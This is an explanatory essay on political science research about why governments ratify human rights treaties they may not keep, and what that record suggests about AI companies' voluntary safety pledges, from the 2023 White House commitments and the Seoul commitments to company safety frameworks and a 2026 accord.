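# What the gap between ratifying and complying with human rights treaties predicts about voluntary AI safety pledges

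## What was promised: human rights treaties and AI safety pledges

In human rights treaties, governments promise one another to respect certain rights of the people they rule, for instance by not torturing prisoners or jailing critics without a fair trial. AI safety pledges are public promises about safety that AI developers make without any law requiring them to. Since 2023, the companies behind the most capable AI models have made several, often at a government's request. The pledges cover how a company will test a model before release and what it will do if the model proves dangerous, for example because it could help an amateur build a biological weapon.

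Governments that ratify human rights treaties and companies that sign AI safety pledges gain goodwill when they sign, but the burden of keeping the promise comes later, and nobody has much power to enforce it. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years measuring what governments do after joining human rights treaties. Many continue to abuse people, some improve, and much of the research examines which governments do which. AI pledges have a record of barely three years, so the treaty research may help predict how companies will act on them, as long as the differences between companies and states do not make the comparison invalid.

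### How a state joins a treaty

*Committed to Rights*, by the political scientist Audrey Comstock, counts sixteen human rights treaties that the United Nations has created since 1945, plus eleven optional protocols (add-on agreements that states join separately). Joining a treaty usually takes two steps, starting with a signature by a government representative. Signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's terms. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks after several treaties of its own, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

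The state then becomes legally bound by formally ratifying the treaty. In some countries this requires a vote of the legislature, while in others the executive decides alone. Ratification can take a long time. The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2009 and has never ratified it. A state that did not sign a treaty can still join later by accession, which has the same legal effect.

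A ratifying state may also attach reservations, statements by which it exempts itself from part of the treaty. *Committed to Rights* reports from the legal literature that most treaties with many members attract few reservations or none, but human rights treaties attract many. One reason is a 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention, in which the International Court of Justice tolerated reservations so that as many states as possible would take part. A count of ratifications may therefore include states that have accepted rather different duties under the same treaty.

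A state can leave the UN Convention against Torture only by written notice, which takes effect a year later. Amendments to the convention need acceptance by two thirds of its members and bind only those that accept them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause.

### What a treaty body can and cannot do

Each of the main treaties has a treaty body, a committee of experts that reviews how member states are carrying out the treaty. Most of its work starts from reports that the states write about themselves. Campaign groups and national human rights institutions can send in "shadow reports" on what they think the government left out. The committee then issues concluding observations, which UNDG, the UN's group of development agencies, describes as practical advice on further steps.

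States should report to treaty committees about every four years, depending on the treaty, but reviews are generally further apart than that, according to the Global Protection Cluster (2022), a network of humanitarian organisations. The timing depends on when the government submits its report and on the committee's backlog. The exception is the Human Rights Committee, which reviews states on a fixed eight-year calendar. *Committed to Rights* cites a UN figure from 2012 showing that only 16 percent of states submitted their reports on time.

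Treaty bodies can also hear complaints from individuals and open inquiries, but only where the state has agreed to it. Their decisions on complaints are "not generally considered binding", according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Treaty Bodies*, but they count as reasoned interpretations of a treaty that does bind the state. Visits are rarer. The Global Protection Cluster names one body that makes them regularly, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which goes to places of detention. No committee can fine a government or overrule its courts, so the strongest step it can take is to publish a document.

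### Why other governments seldom retaliate

Countries comply with many treaties because a breach would hurt another member that can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation is often enough to deter them. If one country breaks a trade agreement by putting a tariff on another's steel, the second country's steelmakers complain to their government, which can respond with its own tariff.

Torture victims are mostly the abusing government's own people, so a foreign government that ignores the abuse loses little that it could measure. It also cannot sensibly retaliate in kind, since mistreating its own prisoners would not punish the other government. It can cut aid or impose sanctions, and some governments do, but those measures usually harm the sender somewhat too.

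Within the treaty system, states have done little to hold each other to their commitments. Several treaties let one member file a complaint against another, but for decades no state did so, and the first cases came in 2018. Governments also rarely challenge each other's reservations. *Committed to Rights* cites an argument by Rosalyn Higgins, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, that states want to keep their own right to make reservations and care little about anyone else's. If a government faces consequences for breaking a human rights treaty, they are therefore more likely to come from its own citizens and courts than from its fellow signatories.

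### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a government promised, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the promise caused. Researchers can measure compliance by comparing a government's conduct with the treaty's text, but to measure effectiveness they have to compare it with how the same government would have behaved in the same years without the promise, which nobody can observe.

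Disability law in the United States shows how much a country's compliance with a treaty can differ from the treaty's effectiveness. The disability convention drew largely on an existing American statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act, and *Committed to Rights* notes that the United States generally complies with the convention despite never having ratified it. If the Senate approved ratification tomorrow and no law or budget changed as a result, an outside monitor would record high compliance from the first day, but the treaty's effectiveness would be zero because no additional buildings would get ramps.

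A treaty can also reduce abuse without producing compliance. A hypothetical government might torture 400 prisoners a year when, without the treaty, it would have tortured 1,000. It is still in gross violation, but the treaty spares 600 people a year. Counting only violators would make this treaty look like a failure and the American ratification look like a success.

The same problem arises when grading AI companies. A developer that already tests its models for weapons risks can pledge to test them and pass every audit without changing anything it does. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked companies to publish what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without it.

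### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On safety, they committed to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its faults and dangerous uses, and to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they committed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run it) and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments, on trust, were to develop tools for recognising AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new models, research risks to society, and build AI to help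 with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a report on a new model exists, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this would let a signer release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without red-teaming it or reporting on it.

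Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered new models more powerful than the signer's own best model instead of the industry's best, so a smaller company's new flagship was included even if it trailed OpenAI's. But signers now had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

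Both versions were meant as a stopgap. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the administration called them only a first step towards binding obligations. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments.

The White House commitments had nothing like a treaty body to monitor compliance or interpret the text. Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring what companies did or reporting it to the public. They also found no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could score anyone. Human rights treaties also contain plenty of vague language, but their committees publish general comments and rulings on complaints that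 gradually settle what the words require.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further. Sixteen organisations signed initially: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included companies from China, the Gulf, South Korea and France as well as North America. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

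Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework, its own rules for handling severe risks, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, test how close its models are to those thresholds, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If no countermeasure can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

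That last promise is the strongest in any of the joint pledges, and as written it could require a company to give up its most valuable product. How much it demands depends on who sets the thresholds. A ban on torture applies to every member in the same words, apart from reservations, which are public. At Seoul, each company agreed to write its own thresholds and to go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below them. A company could fully keep the promise by setting thresholds that none of its models would reach for years.

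The text puts some limits on this. Companies should take input on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But signers noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they owe the public an update with reasons. They may also withhold details that would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

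Supporters did not consider the pledge sufficient. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but wrote that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Campaigners have long hoped for something similar from human rights treaties.

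China has a parallel set of pledges. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They promised to assess safety before release and to continue testing afterwards.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

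Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company names in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR examined, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under these frameworks, companies test for such abilities during training and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company tightens security to prevent theft of the weights and adds safeguards to keep users from accessing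 the dangerous ability. If those measures are not ready, it holds back the release or, in some frameworks, stops development.

The twelve documents differ considerably. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven contained a commitment to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Without such testing, a developer can miss that a model has crossed a threshold. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework. The wording also varies in firmness. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development", while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

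A framework starts as a single company's promise to the public, and the company can rewrite it. That has partly changed in the United States. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

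| Promise | Who signs | What the signer promises | Who checks | Penalty for breach | How to leave or amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human rights treaty | Governments | To respect the listed rights, minus any reservations | A treaty body, working largely from the state's own reports | None that the treaty body can impose | Formal notice, often a year ahead, if the treaty allows exit; amendments need wide acceptance |
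| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight practices, including red-teaming, security for model weights and public reports | Nobody appointed | None in the text | No procedure; intended to last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies by February 2025 | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds | The company itself, with some public reporting | None in the text | The company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons; no exit procedure |
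| A company's own safety framework | One company | Tests, capability thresholds and safeguards; in most cases, conditions for halting | Mainly the company, sometimes with its board or outside reviewers | Usually none in the framework; California law now requires large developers to follow theirs | The company rewrites it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls on frontier models, with checks on whether they work | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None announced; President Trump called it "morally binding" | No procedure reported; the text mentions possible future laws |

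## Theories of why governments sign promises they do not keep

Autocrats can choose whether to join the UN Convention against Torture. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) counts 129 autocratic regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 55 signed the convention and 74 did not. Many autocrats who ratify human rights treaties continue to torture afterwards.

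Scholars give several explanations for why governments sign promises they do not keep, and the differences matter for any voluntary promise. Outsiders should offer help if signers usually break their word because the rules are unclear or the work is beyond them, but help will achieve little if they signed because nobody was going to check.

### Breaches without bad faith

Most governments may mean what they sign and then run into trouble. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed this but admitted that nobody could prove it. Anyone measuring how often states comply would have to decide, for example, how much credit Iraq deserved for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia when it had invaded Iran and Kuwait.

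They found the assumption plausible partly because governments lack the time to reconsider every rule, so officials follow a treaty by default. Negotiators also spend years fitting a treaty to their governments' interests before anyone signs it, and officials generally feel some duty to obey the law.

Chayes and Chayes thought that many breaches came from ambiguity, lack of capacity or the time that change takes. World trade rules banned import quotas, for example, but when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition in the Nixon years, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to "volunteer" to sell less. Because the United States had imposed no quota, it was debatable whether it had broken the rules.

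Some governments lacked the capacity to comply fully with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the figures without technical help. A treaty may also require changes that take a society many years, so an early check makes its members look less compliant than they will eventually be. Chayes and Chayes called human rights an extreme case of this.

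The managerial school in political science treats a breach as a problem to solve with clearer rules, money, advice and more openness about what each government is doing. Its supporters doubt that punishment is worth its drawbacks. They also don't expect perfect compliance, just as most American communities seem content for traffic to average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, so long as nobody goes much faster.

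The managerial school has trouble explaining torture. Ambiguous treaty language may explain a dispute over solitary confinement, but not electric shocks in a police cell. Limited capacity explains more, since a poor state may be unable to retrain or control its police, but it doesn't explain why a president would order torture. Chayes and Chayes also conceded that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them, so the school's assumption of good faith doesn't hold for those governments.

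### Promises that ask for little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states comply with most of their treaties, but thought this was because states mostly agree to do little more than they would have done anyway.

They illustrated the point with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

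A treaty's depth is how far it requires its signers to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why deeper treaties need stronger punishment, Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country raises its own tariffs again for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

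In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Countries unwilling to punish each other can therefore only make shallow agreements, and their compliance record will look excellent.

The history of arms control and pollution treaties gives this some support. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes themselves give a similar example, in which members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

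The two schools explain the history of oil tanker regulation differently. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Regulators then required separate ballast tanks, and nearly every owner installed them despite the expense. Managerial scholars credit transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator around $20,000 a day. Inspection probably needed the threat of detention to be effective, and detention would have been useless if inspectors could not tell which ships to hold.

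Some treaties have made deep cuts without providing for punishment. The START agreement of 1991 reduced the two sides' nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so perhaps the cuts were not as deep as they looked. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a state keeps a demanding promise without the threat of punishment, the theory's defenders can say that it must have wanted to.

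The idea of depth applies directly to AI developers that write their own capability thresholds, because they both set the commitments and carry them out. It fits human rights treaties less well. The torture convention requires almost no change from a country that has already stopped torturing and a great deal from one that hasn't, so on this theory countries that torture should stay out, yet many join. They don't face the kind of retaliation in the tariff model, so they can sign a deep promise as easily as a shallow one.

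### Ratification as a statement

If a government faces no penalty for breaking a promise, it may sign just to be seen signing. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) argued that treaties create law but also let governments declare a position. When outsiders reward the declaration and few of them check how prisoners are treated, a government can get the reward without changing anything. Ratifying may even relieve pressure for reform, because it gives campaigners against torture a concession even if the torture continues.

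A signature of this kind is cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere. Hathaway contrasted human rights treaties with the International Monetary Fund's rules on currency restrictions. Outsiders can easily find out whether a country is complying with the IMF rules, and the political scientist Beth Simmons found that these rules influenced governments.

*Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway, 2007) argues that ratifying is riskier for some governments than for others, mainly because a country's own courts, legislature and voters may force the government to keep its word. A democracy that tortures therefore has much more reason to stay out of the torture convention than a dictatorship that tortures, because nobody at home can make the dictatorship comply. This implies that, other things equal, the countries a treaty would change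 most are less likely to join it.

Democracies do torture. Hathaway's data contain 1,051 cases in which a country that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy had some reported torture in a given year. She graded torture in three steps and looked at how quickly more than 160 countries ratified the convention. Among the most democratic states, each step up in torture was associated with a roughly 30 percent lower chance of ratifying in any year. Among the least democratic, the chance was roughly 40 percent higher, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference.

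So some countries where the convention would have worked probably don't join, while some where it won't work do. Because of this selection effect, members and non-members already differed before anyone signed. A simple comparison of their torture records would mix up that earlier difference with the treaty's effect, and later studies have tried to separate the two.

### Looking for the rewards

The argument that governments ratify for show assumes that some audience rewards them for it. *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons, 2014) looks for such rewards by comparing countries in the years after ratification with similar countries that had not ratified, taking account of how each treated its people. It covers the torture convention, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and two optional commitments that let individuals complain to the treaty bodies.

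They found almost no evidence that donors reward ratification with aid. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with an extra $1.25 of aid per inhabitant from each donor over six years, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only 16 of the 448 other versions of the aid analysis they ran supported any reward. They couldn't rule out small rewards, though, including a gain of $2 per inhabitant over the six years for three of the four agreements. Norwegian and German officials told them that aid did not depend on ratification.

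Trade agreements were the exception. Ratifying the civil rights covenant raised the chance of a new trade agreement with another member by 2.5 percentage points over six years, and accepting individual complaints under the torture convention raised it by 2.6 points. But trade itself did not grow, and ratifiers did not sign more investment treaties.

Praise was even rarer. In 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010, Nielsen and Simmons found 16 that praised a country for joining or carrying out a human rights treaty. Without searching for them, they also came across 31 that criticised countries for violating treaties they had joined. US State Department briefings contained no such praise. On 11 March 2002 a briefing approved of Mexico's work against drug trafficking, but when Mexico accepted individual complaints under the civil rights covenant four days later, the department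 didn't mention it. Amnesty International did not criticise ratifiers any less than other countries.

Some governments may still have signed in the hope of rewards that never came. Nielsen and Simmons think governments would have noticed the lack of rewards and lowered their expectations, which seems reasonable for treaties that had been open for decades. They also did not measure every reward. Hathaway notes, for example, that countries must join the European Convention on Human Rights before they can join the European Union. But foreign audiences seem to have offered very little for most ratifications of UN treaties, so domestic politics is a more promising place to look for a motive.

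### Signals that cost something

A statement is more convincing if a bluffer would have had too much to lose by making it. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending resources at the start, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises an army. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it backs down, as when a president makes a public threat and voters would punish a retreat.

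Ratification takes some legislative time but otherwise requires little up front. If it is a costly signal, it works mainly by tying the government's hands, which it does only if somebody will notice a breach and punish the government for it. Similarly, an AI developer that holds back a finished model has already incurred a cost, whereas a promise to hold back a future model ties the developer's hands only if releasing that model would hurt the developer.

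Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on detection. Being believed is worth 10 to anyone who signs a promise. A careful signer gives up 4 to keep the promise, so it gains 6 by signing. A careless signer would have to give up 12, more than being believed is worth, so it will break the promise if it signs at all. It loses 50 if someone catches it.

Suppose a careless signer gains 10 from signing and loses 50 if detected. With a 10 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is 5, so it still comes out 5 ahead and signs. The careful signer signs too, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by their signatures. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain, so the careless signer stays away and outsiders can trust a signature. The threshold between these outcomes is 20 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 would lower it to 10 percent, so a harsher penalty can make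 up for weaker monitoring.

Signing a promise does not necessarily improve anyone's behavior. Suppose the careful signers were already careful, and signing adds only the cost of paperwork and inspections. The promise then serves as screening, which means it shows who already meant to behave well but changes nobody's conduct. This still helps someone decide whom to trust. But a researcher who compared signers with non-signers would find the signers much better behaved and might wrongly credit the promise.

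The result is different for a signer that would lose 8 by keeping the promise. When the chance of detection is 10 percent, it would lose only 5 on average by breaking the promise, so it signs and cheats. At 30 percent, it would lose 15 by cheating, so it keeps the promise instead and still gains 2 by signing. The benefit of better monitoring in practice therefore depends on how many signers are in this middle group, whose behavior changes with monitoring, and that number can't be derived from the theory.

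The example also holds the value of being believed at 10, which is generous, because sensible outsiders should give signatures little weight if careless signers sign too. Something like this may have happened with aid. When the US Congress barred economic aid to severe human rights violators in 1975, it commissioned reports on each country's conduct to identify them instead of relying on treaty membership.

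Nobody was appointed to check whether companies kept the White House AI commitments of 2023, so the commitments are probably closer to the 10 percent case, unless employees, journalists or outside researchers detect violations.

### Why a torturer might sign a ban on torture

Cheap talk can explain why a dictator might as well sign, but not why dictators who torture heavily would sign more often than those who torture less, which is what Hollyer and Rosendorff found. Autocratic regimes that eventually signed the torture convention were about 15 percent more likely to have the worst score on a three-step scale of torture before signing. The finding is less firm than they suggest, because on a broader five-step scale of political terror the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

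The political scientist James Vreeland proposed in 2008 that the presence of opposition parties leads dictatorships both to torture people and to sign a treaty against it. In a one-party state, few people dare to challenge the government, so it has fewer opponents to torture and nobody presses it to sign anything. Where a dictator tolerates other parties, activists test how much they can say, and the government tortures some who go too far. The same parties also demand concessions, and signing a treaty is a small one.

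This account assumes that the opposition wants a signature even though the government is free to ignore it. The opposition might want one if it expects to use the treaty later. Otherwise it has bargained for something worthless, and it is hard to see why the dictator would need to offer it more than once.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argued in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that some dictators sign because they plan to break the treaty and want their opponents to know it. This works only if dictators who sign and then torture risk some extra penalty, such as prosecution abroad after losing power. In 1998 British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, in London, and the case against him came to rest largely on the torture convention, which his own government had ratified.

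A dictator who might step down under pressure should worry about being arrested abroad, as Pinochet was, but one who is determined to stay in office and to torture whoever tries to remove him expects never to face a foreign court. If only determined dictators are willing to sign the Convention against Torture and keep torturing, the opposition can infer that a ruler who does both will not step down, and some of its members will give up. Chad's Idriss Déby is a possible example. He faced repeated coup attempts from 1990 to 1995, responded with large-scale torture, and signed the convention in 1995.

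Two findings favour this account. Autocrats who joined human rights treaties stayed in office longer than those who did not. The link between torture and later signing also remained, on the three-step scale, after Hollyer and Rosendorff controlled for opposition parties in the legislature, which is hard to reconcile with Vreeland's account if those parties are the whole explanation. But dictators who were already secure might have felt freer to sign, which would also explain why signers stayed in office longer.

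The theory also assumes a lot about the opposition, which must interpret a promise not to torture as a threat. On Vreeland's account, the opposition sees the same promise as a concession. The penalty for breaking the treaty must be large enough to deter a wavering dictator but not a determined one. AI developers have no obvious equivalent motive, since a company would gain little by advertising that it meant to break a safety pledge.

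### What citizens and courts do with a signature

A government's reasons for signing may matter less once other people can use the treaty. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons described how a ratified treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and help campaigners recruit supporters. A government that signed without intending to comply may then have to change its behavior.

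On her account, insincere governments ratify because they are short-sighted or misjudge the consequences. Some may expect to leave those consequences to a successor. Nielsen and Simmons mention her evidence that autocrats tended to ratify the civil rights covenant late in their time in office.

This mechanism depends on courts with some independence and citizens who can organise without being forcibly disappeared. Dictatorships lack both, and established democracies usually have less abuse to correct. Simmons therefore expected treaties to help most in countries part of the way to democracy, and she did find small improvements there. Hollyer and Rosendorff accept that the mechanism is plausible but point out that those countries might have improved without a treaty.

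Hathaway argued that abusive governments stay out of a treaty when they expect it to constrain them, but some governments want the constraint. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that leaders of unstable democracies join human rights agreements to bind their successors. That would fit Hathaway's finding that regimes less than ten years old were more than twice as likely as older ones to ratify the torture convention in a given year, although she attributed this to new governments wanting investment, aid and distance from their predecessors.

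The explanations lead to different expectations about what closer monitoring would achieve:

| Explanation | Who signs | Who complies | What closer monitoring should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial school: breaches come from unclear rules, lack of capacity and slow change | Most governments, generally in good faith | Most, once they have clear rules, help and time | It shows where members need help and reassures the others |
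| Enforcement school: states choose shallow promises | Governments that have to change little | Nearly all, as long as the promise is shallow | Little, unless punishment follows detection |
| Ratification as expression | Governments that want credit for their position | Those that would have behaved well anyway | It makes empty signatures less rewarding |
| Enforcement at home | Well-behaved democracies, and dictatorships of any kind | Mainly democracies | It makes joining riskier for abusive democracies, so fewer may join |
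| Concession to opposition parties | Dictatorships that allow several parties | Few of those dictatorships | It makes the concession more expensive, so dictators may offer it less often |
| Signal of resolve | Dictators determined to stay in power by force | Not the dictators who sign for this reason | It strengthens the signal at first; a high enough cost would deter even determined dictators |
| Use by citizens and courts | Sincere governments, and some that misjudge the consequences | Mostly countries moving towards democracy | It gives campaigners and lawyers evidence to use |

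## Comparing countries that ratified with those that did not

International lawyers long assumed that governments mostly keep the treaties they join, but until the late 1990s hardly anyone had tested this statistically for human rights treaties. The political scientist Linda Camp Keith tested it in 1999 for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and found no relationship between ratification and how governments behaved. Three years later, Hathaway tested more treaties over a longer period and found that countries that ratified sometimes treated people worse than other facts about those countries would predict. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, recalls that this attracted "much dismayed attention" from legal scholars.

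### Hathaway's scores

Hathaway collected data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament. Each observation was a country-year, meaning one country in one year.

For torture, a researcher under her guidance read the US State Department's annual reports from 1985 onwards and scored each country from 1 to 5. A country with no allegations of torture scored 1, one with "occasional" torture scored at least 3, and one with "widespread" or "routine" torture scored 5. A second researcher rescored a fifth of the sample, and the two agreed well. The scores depend heavily on which adjectives American diplomats chose. They also leave out the United States, since the State Department doesn't report on its own country.

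The table gives her averages for ratifiers and non-ratifiers, then the difference that remained after she accounted for other facts about each country. Lower numbers are better throughout, and "no clear difference" means chance could easily explain the result.

| Treaty and measure | Ratifiers | Non-ratifiers | With controls, all countries | With controls, full democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
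| Genocide Convention: genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 | Worse in one version, no clear difference in the other | Better (includes near-full democracies) |
| Convention against Torture: torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | Worse in one version, no clear difference in the other | Worse |
| Article 21 of that convention (complaints by other states): torture | 2.06 | 2.85 | No clear difference | Worse |
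| Civil rights covenant: unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil rights covenant: lack of civil liberties, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Its Optional Protocol (individual complaints): unfair trials | 1.98 | 2.39 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Its Optional Protocol: lack of civil liberties | 2.94 | 4.65 | No clear difference | Better |
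| Convention on the Political Rights of Women: men's share of parliament | 91% | 93% | No clear difference | Better |

On the raw averages, ratifiers look better in every row, though the gap for torture is only 0.06 of a point. For several regional treaties, ratifiers look worse. Members of the Organization of American States that had ratified its torture convention averaged 3.26 for torture, worse than the 2.96 average for members that had not.

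### Ratification among the best and worst governments

Comparing averages can hide how often the countries with the worst records ratify. Hathaway's *The Cost of Commitment* reports that 47 percent of countries with the most recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50 percent of those with none. For the torture convention, the rate was roughly 40 percent both for countries with the most recorded torture and for those with the least.

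The genocide comparison is less reliable than it sounds. Between the lowest and highest levels of killing, the ratification rate varies erratically, from 85 percent where 1,000 to 2,000 people died in a year to under 10 percent where 16,000 to 32,000 did. Hathaway plotted any level of killing with at least fifteen country-years of data. One long-lived regime could supply many of those, so the 47 percent figure may describe only a few governments.

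By her figures, among countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, those with the worst torture had ratified the torture convention 51 percent of the time, about as often as those with the least. But only 2 percent of those with the worst torture had accepted Article 21, the convention's optional clause on complaints, compared with 42 percent of those with the least. Nearly every country that accepted Article 21 also agreed in the same year to let individuals complain.

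Individuals brought only 154 complaints in the convention's first thirteen years, and other states brought none. Even so, democracies that tortured heavily almost never accepted Article 21. Whether a democracy accepted complaints was a much better guide to how it treated its prisoners than whether it had ratified.

### What was left after controls

A rich, peaceful democracy is likely to torture less than a poor country at war, regardless of which treaties they have signed. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected score from its level of democracy, income, population, wars, trade, dependence on aid and previous year's score. She then checked whether the number of years since ratification helped to explain the difference between the actual and expected scores.

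In her main version, she also gave each country its own baseline, which removes any lasting difference between countries such as Norway and Syria. That version mostly compares each country with itself at other times. Without the baselines, the analysis also compares countries with one another.

The two worrying results for UN treaties each appeared in only one version of the analysis. Countries that ratified the Genocide Convention did worse than expected when the analysis included the baselines (628 country-years), but not when it left them out (3,919 country-years). Countries that ratified the torture convention did worse than expected only when the baselines were left out. That suggests that they tortured more than similar countries that had not ratified, but it doesn't show that they tortured more after ratifying.

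Hathaway's method does not produce results in points on the torture scale, so the size of the torture result is hard to state. As a rough guide, ten years of membership shifted the prediction about as much as an extra fifth of a point on the previous year's score would have.

Some regional treaties looked worse. Ratifying the American torture convention was associated with more torture in both versions of the analysis. Ratifying the European Convention on Human Rights was associated with trials that were less fair, but Hathaway had only 25 country-years of data for one version and 65 for the other. Two results that favoured regional treaties disappeared when she reran the analysis with fewer controls.

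Full democracies, the countries scoring 10 out of 10, were a partial exception. Those that ratified did better than expected on some measures but worse on torture. The gain for women was tiny, with the share of men in parliament 0.04 percentage points lower for each year of membership. When Hathaway widened the group to countries scoring 6 or more, only the favourable result for genocide remained. Saying that treaties work in democracies therefore overstates her findings.

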